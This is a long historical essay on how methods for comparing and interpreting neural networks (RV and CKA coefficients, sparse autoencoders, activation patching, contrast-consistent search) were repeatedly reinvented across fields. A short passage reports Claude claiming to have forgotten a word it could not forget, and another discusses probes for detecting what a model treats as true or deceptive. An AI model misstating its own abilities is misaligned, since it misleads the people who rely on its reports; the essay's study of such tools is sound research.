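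Machine learning had its own line of work on *kernels*, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. Researchers defined an alignment between kernels in 2001 and a related test of independence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, in 2005. With the simplest kernel, the criterion is the numerator of the RV formula, up to a constant. Purdom linked kernels to RV in print in 2006 by defining an "RV for kernels", 13 years before CKA became a tool for comparing networks. Josse and Holmes cite Purdom's definition, but they found that the machine learning literature still made no connection with RV.

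Deep learning researchers took up the question again in 2015. In work on *convergent learning*, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues matched units between networks by how strongly their activations correlated, and found that some units had close counterparts while others had none. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection, and checked whether the combined network still classified images well. This method, now called *model stitching*, tests whether one network can use the other's representation, which correlations cannot establish.

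*SVCCA*, published in 2017, first discards the directions in which a network's activations vary least, then applies canonical correlation analysis, a 1936 method that looks for the combinations of units in each network that correlate best. Kornblith and colleagues cite a 2003 report that had already combined these two steps. They also note that statisticians know one common summary of canonical correlations as Yanai's GCD measure, and that statistical software reports nearly the same number under the name Pillai's trace.

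*Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (April 2019) still described RSA as "unexplored" for comparing deep networks with each other. That was fair for large modern networks, but Laakso and Cottrell had used a very similar method on small ones 19 years earlier. The split between fields persisted even after the similarities were plain. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) notes that neuroscientists mostly use RSA and deep learning researchers mostly use CKA, although both belong to one general approach. In 2024, Alex Williams proved that RSA with an extra centring step is equivalent to CKA.

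### Finding the matching layer

Besides renaming a coefficient, Kornblith and colleagues devised a test with a known answer, which the field had lacked. If two networks have the same design, the third layer of one should resemble the other's third layer more than its fifth. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points and, for each layer, checked whether a measure gave the corresponding layer in every other network the highest similarity score.

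Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the methods based on canonical correlation, including SVCCA. Some methods in current use therefore did no better than random guessing, which would have scored roughly 10%.

The paper also explains why. Canonical correlation ignores any change to a network's activations that a linear map could undo, including enormous changes of scale, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary counts as much as one in which they vary a lot. When a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, linear combinations of its units can generally reproduce any pattern across those inputs, so every such layer gets the same score. CKA gives more weight to the directions with the most variation, which separately trained networks tend to share.

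The advantage was much smaller when the researchers repeated the test on Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Every method passed. Depending on where in a layer they took the activations, linear CKA found the right partner 74% to 96% of the time, and one version of canonical correlation did so 88% to 95% of the time. The 99.3% result came from a different kind of network, so it is the wrong figure to quote as evidence about language models.

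CKA was also useful for diagnosis. When the researchers made a classifier eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers had nearly the same representations as the last one. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

A high CKA score still does not show that two networks work alike. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that moving some of the activations can raise or lower the score almost at will, without changing what the network does.

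### Unrelated representations that score near 1

A more basic problem is that two unrelated representations score close to 1 when a layer has many more units than there are inputs.

Suppose every activation in both networks is an independent random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each network has 10,000 units. Each diagonal entry in the table XXᵀ compares an input with itself by adding up 10,000 squares, so it comes to about 10,000. Each entry off the diagonal compares two different inputs, and its positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving something like 100 in either direction. The same is true of YYᵀ. Because both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, the score with 100 inputs is about 0.99, even though the two networks have nothing in common except that each input resembles itself.

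Smilde, Kiers and colleagues (2009), in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*, ran into this in genomics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a handful of animals. They worked out an approximation for random data. When both datasets have p features and n samples, it simplifies to

RV ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

With 100 features and 100 samples, pure noise scores 0.50. Smilde's group proposed a *modified RV coefficient*, which deletes the diagonal of both tables before comparing them. Josse and Holmes report that in the group's simulation with 20 samples and 100 features, the ordinary coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99 as the data went from unrelated to strongly related, while the modified one rose from 0 to 1.

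Others had already noticed that RV is high by chance. In 1995 Frédérique Kazi-Aoual and colleagues derived the exact average of RV over all possible shufflings of the inputs:

average RV = √(βₓ × βᵧ) / (n − 1)

Here β measures how many directions a representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all the units vary together, and it equals the number of units if they vary independently and equally. In the example with four inputs, β is 2 for the first network and 1 for the second, so the average is √2 / 3 = 0.47, which makes the score of 0.71 look less impressive.

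The example is small enough to check by hand. Shuffling the second network's inputs can produce only three different patterns, apart from a change of sign that makes no difference. The last column uses an estimator that Le Song and colleagues published in 2007 for the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion. It also deletes the diagonals, then corrects for the columns having been shifted to average zero. Using it in the CKA formula gives *debiased CKA*.

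| Second network's activations | CKA or RV | Modified RV | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1), the original | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The modified RV coefficient removes more than half of the bias here, and debiased CKA removes all of it. Claus-Dieter Mayer and colleagues had pointed out in 2011 that the modified RV was still slightly biased. With a thousand inputs, the difference between the two measures hardly matters.

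Machine learning researchers had found the essential repair, deleting the diagonal, two years before Smilde's group found it in genomics. The repair is another of Merton's multiples, and machine learning researchers did not need the bioinformatics literature to fix CKA.

### A correction that kept arriving

Kornblith and colleagues trace the formula to its origin and credit earlier work. They cite Robert and Escoufier, Tucker, Laakso and Cottrell, the RSA papers, and a 1984 survey of matrix correlations, and they mention that Song's unbiased estimator exists. But they don't cite what statisticians learned over the 40 years after the formula's introduction about how RV behaves when samples are few, including Kazi-Aoual's average and the modified coefficient, and they don't use the warning this work provides.

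Jessica Thompson, Yoshua Bengio and Marc Schönwiesner pointed out the problem with CKA almost at once, at a computational neuroscience conference in 2019, where they used the modified RV to compare network layers. Bioinformaticians were also still working on the bias. In November 2019, *Another look at matrix correlations* offered a further correction for RV, and Yao, Zhang and Zou (2020), in *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations for high dimensional genomic data*, explained the bias again with Smilde's formula.

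Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) say in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that Kornblith's group adopted the debiased estimator in an updated version of their paper. Murphy's group wrote their own paper because studies using plain CKA were still appearing. They compared a 1,024-by-1,024 block of random numbers with other random blocks that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plain CKA rose steadily as the blocks got wider (from about 0.07 to 0.71 by Smilde's formula), while debiased CKA and the modified RV stayed at zero.

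They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people looking at 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that each was paired with the wrong image. Plain CKA hardly fell, but debiased CKA dropped to zero for the shuffled scans and stayed slightly above zero for the real ones. Only the debiased version reproduced the well-established finding that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers.

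A rough calculation shows how misleading the plain score can be. The scans covered an average of 997 points in the primary visual cortex but only 112 in one of the face-selective areas. If both sets of measurements were pure noise, Smilde's formula would give about 0.76 for the visual cortex and 0.37 for the face-selective area when each was compared with a very wide network layer. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for a real difference between the two brain areas.

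Murphy and colleagues cite Robert and Escoufier, Smilde, Thompson and the genomics papers, and they thank Thompson for a discussion. Within a year, the older work was again overlooked. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) prints Smilde's formula for random data in almost the same form, but credits it to Murphy's paper and cites neither Smilde nor RV. Murphy's group had named the source, so a reader needed to follow only one more reference to find it.

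Chun's group added an estimator that corrects for sampling both inputs and neurons, which the older papers lack. Debiased CKA corrects for having few inputs, which inflates the score, but its scores are too low when researchers can record only some of the neurons. If a brain region uses 300 directions equally and each of two recordings covers 200 neurons, two perfectly matching representations score only about 0.40. To check the new estimator, the researchers split the electrodes in one area of a monkey's visual cortex into two groups, which should match perfectly. The new estimator gave a score close to 1, while the older ones gave scores well below 1.

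*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) studied the same problem, also without citing Smilde or RV. It constructed an example in which the model that is more similar to a brain appears less similar when only 30 neurons are recorded. That comparison used canonical correlation, but CKA also falls when neurons are missing. This error matters mainly to neuroscientists, since anyone who has a network's weights can read every unit. The inflated scores are the main problem for people who compare AI models.

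The effect of this gap is hard to judge because nobody has rechecked the papers that used plain CKA to see which conclusions still hold. Some may well be affected. Kornblith found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Chance would also produce a trend of this kind, but untrained networks scored much lower, which suggests that chance was not the whole explanation. In 2023 another group trained networks to increase their CKA with recordings from monkeys, and Murphy's group notes that the paper doesn't specify the debiased version.

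### Do models converge?

The bias became more important in 2024, when Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that as models get larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one model has seen only images and another only text. On this view, the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world that produced both the images and the text. If that is right, findings about one capable model should often carry over to others.

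The observation has a long history. Laakso and Cottrell had found similar representations in networks with differently encoded inputs, and researchers working on convergent learning and model stitching had studied whether separately trained networks agree. Huh and colleagues discuss some of this work, including stitching. They mainly added the link with scale, the comparison between images and text, and an explanation of why networks should agree.

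Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and either can raise a score by chance. Width produces the bias described above. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match will be higher by chance alone. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of the trend these two effects explain.

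Their remedy derives from Mantel's shuffling. They randomly shuffle which caption goes with which image many times, recomputing the score each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set the new zero at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images.

Before the correction, linear CKA between the vision and language models rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. Other measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs also lost their trend. However, a measure based on how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance value is around 1% whatever the width of the models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models become similar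 in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

This weakens the original claim less than the contrast between the two philosophers suggests. Huh's group had relied mainly on the neighbour measure, and a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. But the surviving result is weaker than safety researchers might want. Two models can both represent a lie as close to other lies and still encode that similarity differently, so a direction that represents deception in one model may not have an obvious equivalent in the other.

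Other tests suggest that convergence depends on conditions. Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that the amount of information two kinds of data share determines whether their representations align and whether alignment improves performance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The rewritten representations usually had more neighbours in common than the originals did, especially between image models and text models. In Huh's data, one family of image models had resembled the others surprisingly little, but the rewriting closed most of that gap.

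The neighbour count also dates back to 1983, when Jerome Friedman and Lawrence Rafsky proposed connecting each observation to its nearest neighbours in each of two datasets and counting the connections that appear in both. This is the same measure apart from scaling. Gröger and colleagues cite both the RV coefficient and its 2009 correction, but credit the neighbour count to Huh's paper and do not mention Friedman and Rafsky.

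## Superposition, sparse dictionaries and activation patching: two communities studying language models

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models long before anyone used them to compare language models with image models. They wanted to find the concepts a network uses, which its individual units often don't reveal. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more *features* than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog".

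Two groups of researchers have used tools of this kind to study the internals of language models. One came out of computational linguistics and was publishing on the subject by 2016. The other, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, came largely out of AI safety and turned to language models in 2021. It often did not cite the older group.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two units and has to store three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

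w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by multiplying each arrow by the value of its feature and adding up the results. A later unit reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching entry of that feature's arrow and adding the products. The same calculation on two arrows measures how much they overlap. The result is 1 for an arrow with itself and −1/2 for any two different arrows.

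If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A unit that turns negative sums into zero changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active with a value of 1, each reduces the other's reading by a half, and the unit gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right features show up at half their strength. A weak feature can disappear next to a strong one. With values of 1 and 0.4, the weaker one reads −0.1, which becomes zero. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

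The scheme therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is rarely active. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is active half the time. Researchers call the false contributions *interference*.

The first unit responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to two. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Superposition makes units polysemantic, but polysemantic units aren't proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perpendicular arrows, which don't interfere, also produce polysemantic units if they are rotated away from the axes.

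Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. How many features a layer can usefully hold depends on the method used to read them. In the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, doubling the number of features active at once nearly quadruples the dimensions required for a purely linear method, but only about doubles them for a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations.

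### How a sparse autoencoder finds the arrows

Researchers studying a trained network don't know the direction that represents each feature. They have only the activations, one point in space for each input. But if the features are rare, the points are not spread evenly. In the example, nearly all of them lie on one of three rays that leave the origin 120 degrees apart. Each ray points in the direction of one feature, so a method that finds the rays also finds the features.

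A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this by trial and error. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic used on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation pattern x, an encoder computes a value for each candidate feature, and a decoder uses these values to rebuild x from a *dictionary* of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

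fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights eᵢ and the constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing x. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty on the coefficients leads training to the true arrows. A dictionary with four directions (right, left, up and down) can rebuild every point in the plane perfectly. But to rebuild w₂ it needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of 1.37, and its average penalty over the three arrows is 1.24. A dictionary that contains the arrows needs only one entry for each, for a penalty of 1. Both dictionaries rebuild the arrows without error, so the one that contains them has the lower training loss.

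The sparsity penalty also makes features come out slightly below their real values, because shrinking a feature a little lowers the penalty by more than it adds in error. With λ = 0.2, a feature whose true value is 1 comes out as 0.9. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage a well-known problem and think it significantly harms their results.

A sparse autoencoder is also a shortcut for *sparse coding*, an older method that runs a separate search for every input and is more accurate but much slower. The search looks for the smallest feature values that rebuild the point exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, those are 1, 1, 0, so sparse coding recovers the true values that the simple readings cut in half. The autoencoder has to compute its feature values in a single step, and in this example no choice of weights can read feature 1 correctly when it is active alone, when it is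 active with another feature and when it is absent.

### The idea before it reached language models

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared ways a group of neurons could represent a set of items. If there are sixteen items, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, a brain could use sixteen neurons, one per item, or eight, one for each shape and one for each colour. It could also number the items in binary and use only four. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats the binary code as an early relative of superposition, since it represents more items than there are neurons.

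A binary code resembles superposition only in that both can represent more items than there are neurons. If the codes 0011 and 0101 are active together, the neurons show 0111, the code for a third item, so a binary code suits a brain that has to represent one thing at a time. Superposition concerns what happens when features sometimes occur together, and Elhage and colleagues say this was not a central concern in the neuroscience they had come across.

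Bruno Olshausen and David Field came much closer to the later method in 1996. They looked for a dictionary of small image patches that could rebuild any piece of a natural photograph from a few entries at a time. The entries they found resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Like the objective above, theirs combined an error with a penalty on activity. However, they used neurons as the sparse factors that explain an image, whereas interpretability researchers treat neurons as the data and look for the sparse factors behind them. In the following decade, mathematicians working on *compressed sensing* proved when a sparse list of numbers can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is the same question as how many features fit in a given number of neurons.

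Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a related problem in 2012. They called a representation *entangled* if it mixes the separate causes of variation in the data, such as an object's lighting and orientation, and many researchers have since tried to train networks that keep these causes apart. As Templeton and colleagues note, researchers studying disentanglement generally assume that there are no more features than dimensions. The features can then be perpendicular arrows, and a suitable rotation gives each one its own unit. No rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions, as with three features in a plane.

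In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed the same hypothesis and the same remedy for word *embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They argued that the embedding of a word with several senses is a weighted sum of one vector for each sense, and they too described the senses as lying in "superposition". They recovered the senses using sparse coding, with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, several times the number of dimensions in the embeddings. In this kind of analysis, "apple" comes out as 0.22 of a direction for mobile phones and computing, 0.16 of one for fruit, 0.09 of one for dessert, and so on. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues had already published sparse word vectors with more entries than the originals in 2015. But these embeddings gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so the method had still not been tried on the changing activations inside a language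 model.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) learned a single dictionary of directions for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and searched for the sparse combination of directions behind each activation pattern. To interpret a direction, they looked at the 1,000 words in context that activated it most.

One direction represented "left" in the sense of "departed". In the lowest layer it responded to every kind of "left", including left wings and left hands, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb. A classifier that used this direction's activation alone to decide whether "left" was a verb scored 96.5 out of 100, against 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Some directions were unexpected, such as one that responded to conversions between units, as in "56 inches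 (140 cm)", and another that responded to any text that repeats itself. Yun's group also tested a direction for strings of adjectives by rewriting a sentence. The direction's activation fell from 9.5 to 6.2 when they swapped in neutral adjectives, and it was zero for an unrelated sentence.

The paper argued for dictionaries on the grounds that the usual tool, the probe, could find only what researchers already expected. A probe is a classifier, and to train one that detects verbs, somebody has to think of verbs first. Templeton's group made the same argument for sparse autoencoders three years later.

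### The idea after 2020

Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI arrived at superposition by studying image classifiers. Their 2020 online article, *Zoom In*, described polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and proposed superposition as an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues trace earlier reports of such neurons to 2015 in artificial networks and 2007 in animal brains. They also cite theoretical work by Geoffrey Hinton from 1981, which suggested that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. At least one of Olah's co-authors, Gabriel Goh, already knew of superposition because he had studied it in embeddings. Templeton and colleagues now credit that work, alongside Arora's, as the source of the modern notion.

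By 2022 Olah and several colleagues were at Anthropic, where Elhage's group tested the hypothesis. They invented features, so that they knew the right answer, and trained a tiny network to compress them into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features in two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. If they were always active, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular arrows and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon point partly the same way, which causes small false readings that a network can remove by subtracting a constant. Triangles like the one above also appeared. A version that could not turn negative readings into zero never used superposition.

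None of the older work had done this experiment. Arora's and Yun's groups assumed a sparse structure and found that the assumption produced sensible dictionaries. Elhage's group showed that training can produce superposition by itself, and identified when it does. They also trained a small network to calculate the absolute values of features in superposition, which showed that it could compute with those features as well as store them. They admitted it was very unclear whether large models behave the same way.

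Elhage and colleagues wrote in their introduction that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea," and the first version cited Thorpe, Bengio, compressed sensing and a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field. For earlier speculation within interpretability, however, they cited only two papers, both by members of their group. Readers then wrote in with more earlier work. Because the paper was a web page, Elhage and colleagues could revise it, and they added a section on sparse coding, a list of further connections to earlier work, and a remark that assuming something like superposition had already helped people find interpretable structure.

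Lee Sharkey and two colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to recover features from toy data. In the autumn of 2023, Hoagy Cunningham's team and a team at Anthropic reported success with the method on language models. Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), reports breaking down 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features.

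*Scaling Monosemanticity* followed in May 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 directions were active on a typical word or word fragment, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of ten million words and fragments, so the useful number was closer to 12 million. The dictionaries included directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, security holes in computer code, and deception.

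The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by setting features by hand. In one test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its design does not allow this. They then fixed a feature for internal conflict at twice its highest normal value, and Claude gave the word and wrote that it could not really forget it.

The later work shares its hypothesis with Yun's paper and applies the same kind of mathematics to the same kind of object. The later teams replaced the slow search with an encoder, which made it practical to use millions of directions. They also changed features and observed the model's output, which showed that some features affect what the model does. Yun's group had instead changed the input and observed the feature, an experiment that matters less to anyone who hopes to control a model. Most of the later results were therefore new, although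 the method was mostly old. It is less clear how good those results are, since autoencoders whose directions barely move from a random starting point do nearly as well on several common tests.

By 2024 earlier work was getting reasonable credit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning to Olshausen and Field, and list Arora, Goh, Faruqui, Yun and others who explored it before the recent excitement. They write that many of these papers anticipated current thinking "despite often using different language". They seem to be wrong in calling Yun's dictionary "non-overcomplete", meaning that it had no more directions than dimensions, because Yun's paper says that it typically has more. Their description makes the earlier work look less like the later work. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own website and did not post it to a preprint server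 until May 2026.

The gap between Yun's paper and the autoencoders of 2023 probably did little harm. Elhage's group cited Olshausen and Field's work from the start, and the sparse autoencoder descends from that work. A reader who followed up on Yun's paper in 2021 might have begun looking for features in larger language models about two years sooner, but it was the toy models that convinced many people the search was worthwhile.

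### Activation patching

A dictionary or a probe shows that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. *Activation patching* tests this by replacing part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another and checking whether the output changes.

Jesse Vig and colleagues used activation patching in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". For this prompt, they set a single unit to the value it has for "The man said that" and changed nothing else. If "he" then becomes more likely, the unit carries some of the gender information. The same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues did the same kind of swap on a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, to find out whether the network computed the relation between two words as an intermediate step.

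Many people nevertheless came to think the technique was invented in 2022. That year, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added random noise to the model's representation of the name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time until it did. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, credited activation patching to Meng's paper in a popular guide to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, correct this attribution in a footnote that names Vig and Geiger.

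This is the clearest match among the methods here. Corrupting the input with noise is new, but both methods share the essential operation of running a network with some activations transplanted from another run. The paper by Meng's group discusses Vig's, but a later guide, which more newcomers read than either paper, left out the credit to Vig. Similarly, a later paper credited Smilde's formula for random data to the people who had cited it.

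### Causal scrubbing and contrast-consistent search

Two other methods that safety researchers published in December 2022 have looser connections to what came before.

*Causal scrubbing*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tests an explanation of how a network performs a task. An explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable at certain points in the network. If a model supposedly judges a film review by only one adjective, then activity caused by the rest of the text can be replaced with activity from another review. The method makes every such replacement the explanation permits. If performance falls sharply, the explanation left out something that matters.

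Geiger and colleagues had been developing a theory of *causal abstraction* since 2020. The researcher starts with a simple model of how the task might be done, with a few variables and rules, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then changes a variable in the simple model and transplants the corresponding activity into the matching part of the network. If the simple model is right, its output and the network's output change in the same way.

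Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both test explanations by swapping activations, and Geiger's group later described causal scrubbing in the terms of their own theory. The methods are related but not the same, because causal scrubbing mainly checks that what an explanation leaves out can safely be left out, while causal abstraction checks that what the explanation includes has the effects it predicts.

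*Contrast-consistent search*, by Collin Burns and colleagues, tries to discover whether a model internally treats a statement as true, without anyone telling it which statements are true. The researcher turns each question into a pair, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". A probe reads the model's activations and gives the two statements probabilities p and q of being true. Training minimises

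(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term favours probabilities far from 0.5. Nothing in the formula determines which statement is true, so the probe may give high probabilities to false statements and low ones to true statements.

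Probes were at least six years old by then, and people had trained some of them without labels. The formula, and the idea of using logical consistency in place of an answer key, appear to be new. So the method was a new kind of probe, introduced under a name that didn't identify it as one. The separation between the two communities may have done some harm. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant random word to the questions, and found that the probe could learn to detect the word instead of the truth. Researchers who study probes had already spent years on the problem of what a successful probe has found.

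### How there came to be two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split to an accident of timing. In 2016, researchers in computational linguistics began publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. By 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, which was immediately one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. By 2020 they also had a track at the association's main conference. They used probes, examined single neurons, and mapped which earlier words a model attends to.

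Most machine learning researchers paid little attention to this work. The prestigious problems were then in computer vision. By Saphra's count, papers at the 2020 ICML conference that cited the leading vision conference outnumbered those that cited any of the linguists' conferences by more than three to one. Interpretability mostly meant *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, and confidence in them was falling. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on neurons and their connections from saliency maps. His approach was new in vision, but when he and others moved to language models in 2021, they entered a field where people had been doing similar work for five years.

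Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or outside machine learning, because they thought that advanced AI might threaten humanity and that understanding it would help. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of the newcomers' research until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider safety community opposed formal publication, arguing that it would help others build dangerous systems. Many linguists did not know that the mechanistic researchers existed, and those researchers may have taken the linguists' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

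Teaching material prolonged the separation. Popular guides and tutorials tended to begin their lists of work on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a student who started from one would have had no particular reason to look further back. Nanda's 2022 guide said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability and pointed to differences of culture and taste, but it drew no technical line between the two.

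The linguists' annoyance became public in 2023, after mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations but complained that it ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others wrote that particular findings were not new.

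Most of these complaints are single social media posts by people whose own field had gone uncited. Saphra and Wiegreffe also belong to that field, although Olah and Nanda were among those who gave them comments. Their essay is strongest on publishing habits and reading lists, which anyone can check. They also acknowledge that the newcomers did original work. One example is the *induction head*, part of a mechanism that lets a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some components find an earlier "A", and others pick up whatever came after it. Linguists had described what single components of this sort attend to, but not how two of them work together. Yun's group had found a direction for repeated text but left how the model computes it for later.

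### Casper's critique and the replies

The most detailed accusation came from inside the safety community, in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of blog posts by Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT. He explained the aim of the series in an interview with Daniel Filan, saying that interpretability should help people find and fix faults in models and that the field was not yet reliably producing tools for that. He thought too much of the safety community's effort went into basic understanding.

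In one post, Casper accused the safety community of reinventing or renaming other people's work. He had heard its members advise beginners to start projects instead of reading much. Yet in a survey of interpretability methods that he co-wrote, only 4 of the 21 subsections consisted largely of the community's work, so there was plenty to read elsewhere. His main example was superposition, which he regarded as the same problem that Bengio's successors had long studied under the name entanglement. He also mentioned Thorpe and Arora. He argued that having two vocabularies cuts a generation of researchers off from useful methods, and said it had confused him personally.

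Casper also listed a network by Elhage and others in which neurons in the same layer compete, a design meant to make each neuron's meaning clearer. They had said little about earlier designs of this type, although AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, already had a form of competition between neurons. Casper objected to the name "contrast-consistent search" and preferred "contrastive probing". He also compared mechanistic interpretability to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match a given behaviour, which has its own textbooks and is known to be very hard.

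Some readers were grateful. One who worked on value learning, another area of AI safety, saw the same pattern there. Others disagreed for several reasons.

One reply was that renaming an old idea can be productive, because people don't see every consequence of what they know and a new description may lead them to consequences they had missed. Casper agreed that this happens but said nobody had shown it happening here. The name "superposition" does have some merit. It implies that there are too many features for each to have its own unit, whereas "entanglement" suggests that they could in principle be separated that way. This difference led researchers to sparse dictionaries.

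Another reader observed that academics always grumble about missing citations, and that with hindsight one can find forerunners for almost any paper. This reader cared whether an older paper had made the same points with very similar experiments, and saw none that had. Casper replied that his real concern was the confusion and duplicated effort that missing citations caused. The reader then asked for a concrete case of somebody claiming a result as new when it was in an earlier paper. No such case has turned up for Elhage's toy models. The history of activation patching comes closer, but the mistake there was in the guide, which credited the wrong paper.

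One objection to the comparison with program synthesis was that "reinvention" was too strong a word. This seems right, because Casper was recommending a literature that might help, and did not identify a result that mechanistic interpretability researchers had repeated.

A reader suggested that causal scrubbing duplicated Geiger's work. The researchers who developed it replied that they had known that work well before they wrote their post and thought their method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. Their reply gives the reason for the missing citation, which usually has to be guessed from a reference list. A reviewer who asked about Geiger would probably have got the citation added before publication, but forum posts have no reviewers, and here a reader raised the issue only after the post was published.

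Casper was right that the safety community read too narrowly. He mostly urged it to read research on disentanglement, which he wrote had produced useful methods while the community had produced none. That was a fair point in early 2023, but the community turned out to need the literature on sparse coding, which gave it a useful method later that year.

### The overlap by 2026

By 2024 both groups were using the label "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the millions that charities concerned about AI risk had put into the field and to the many beginners who were asking to work on it. Some linguists adopted the term to show that they were taking part in the same discussion. Mechanistic researchers were slower to move toward the linguists. They went to general machine learning conferences or founded their own workshops, and mostly stayed away from the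 linguists' venues. One deterrent had been the linguistics association's restrictions on preprints, which it dropped in 2024.

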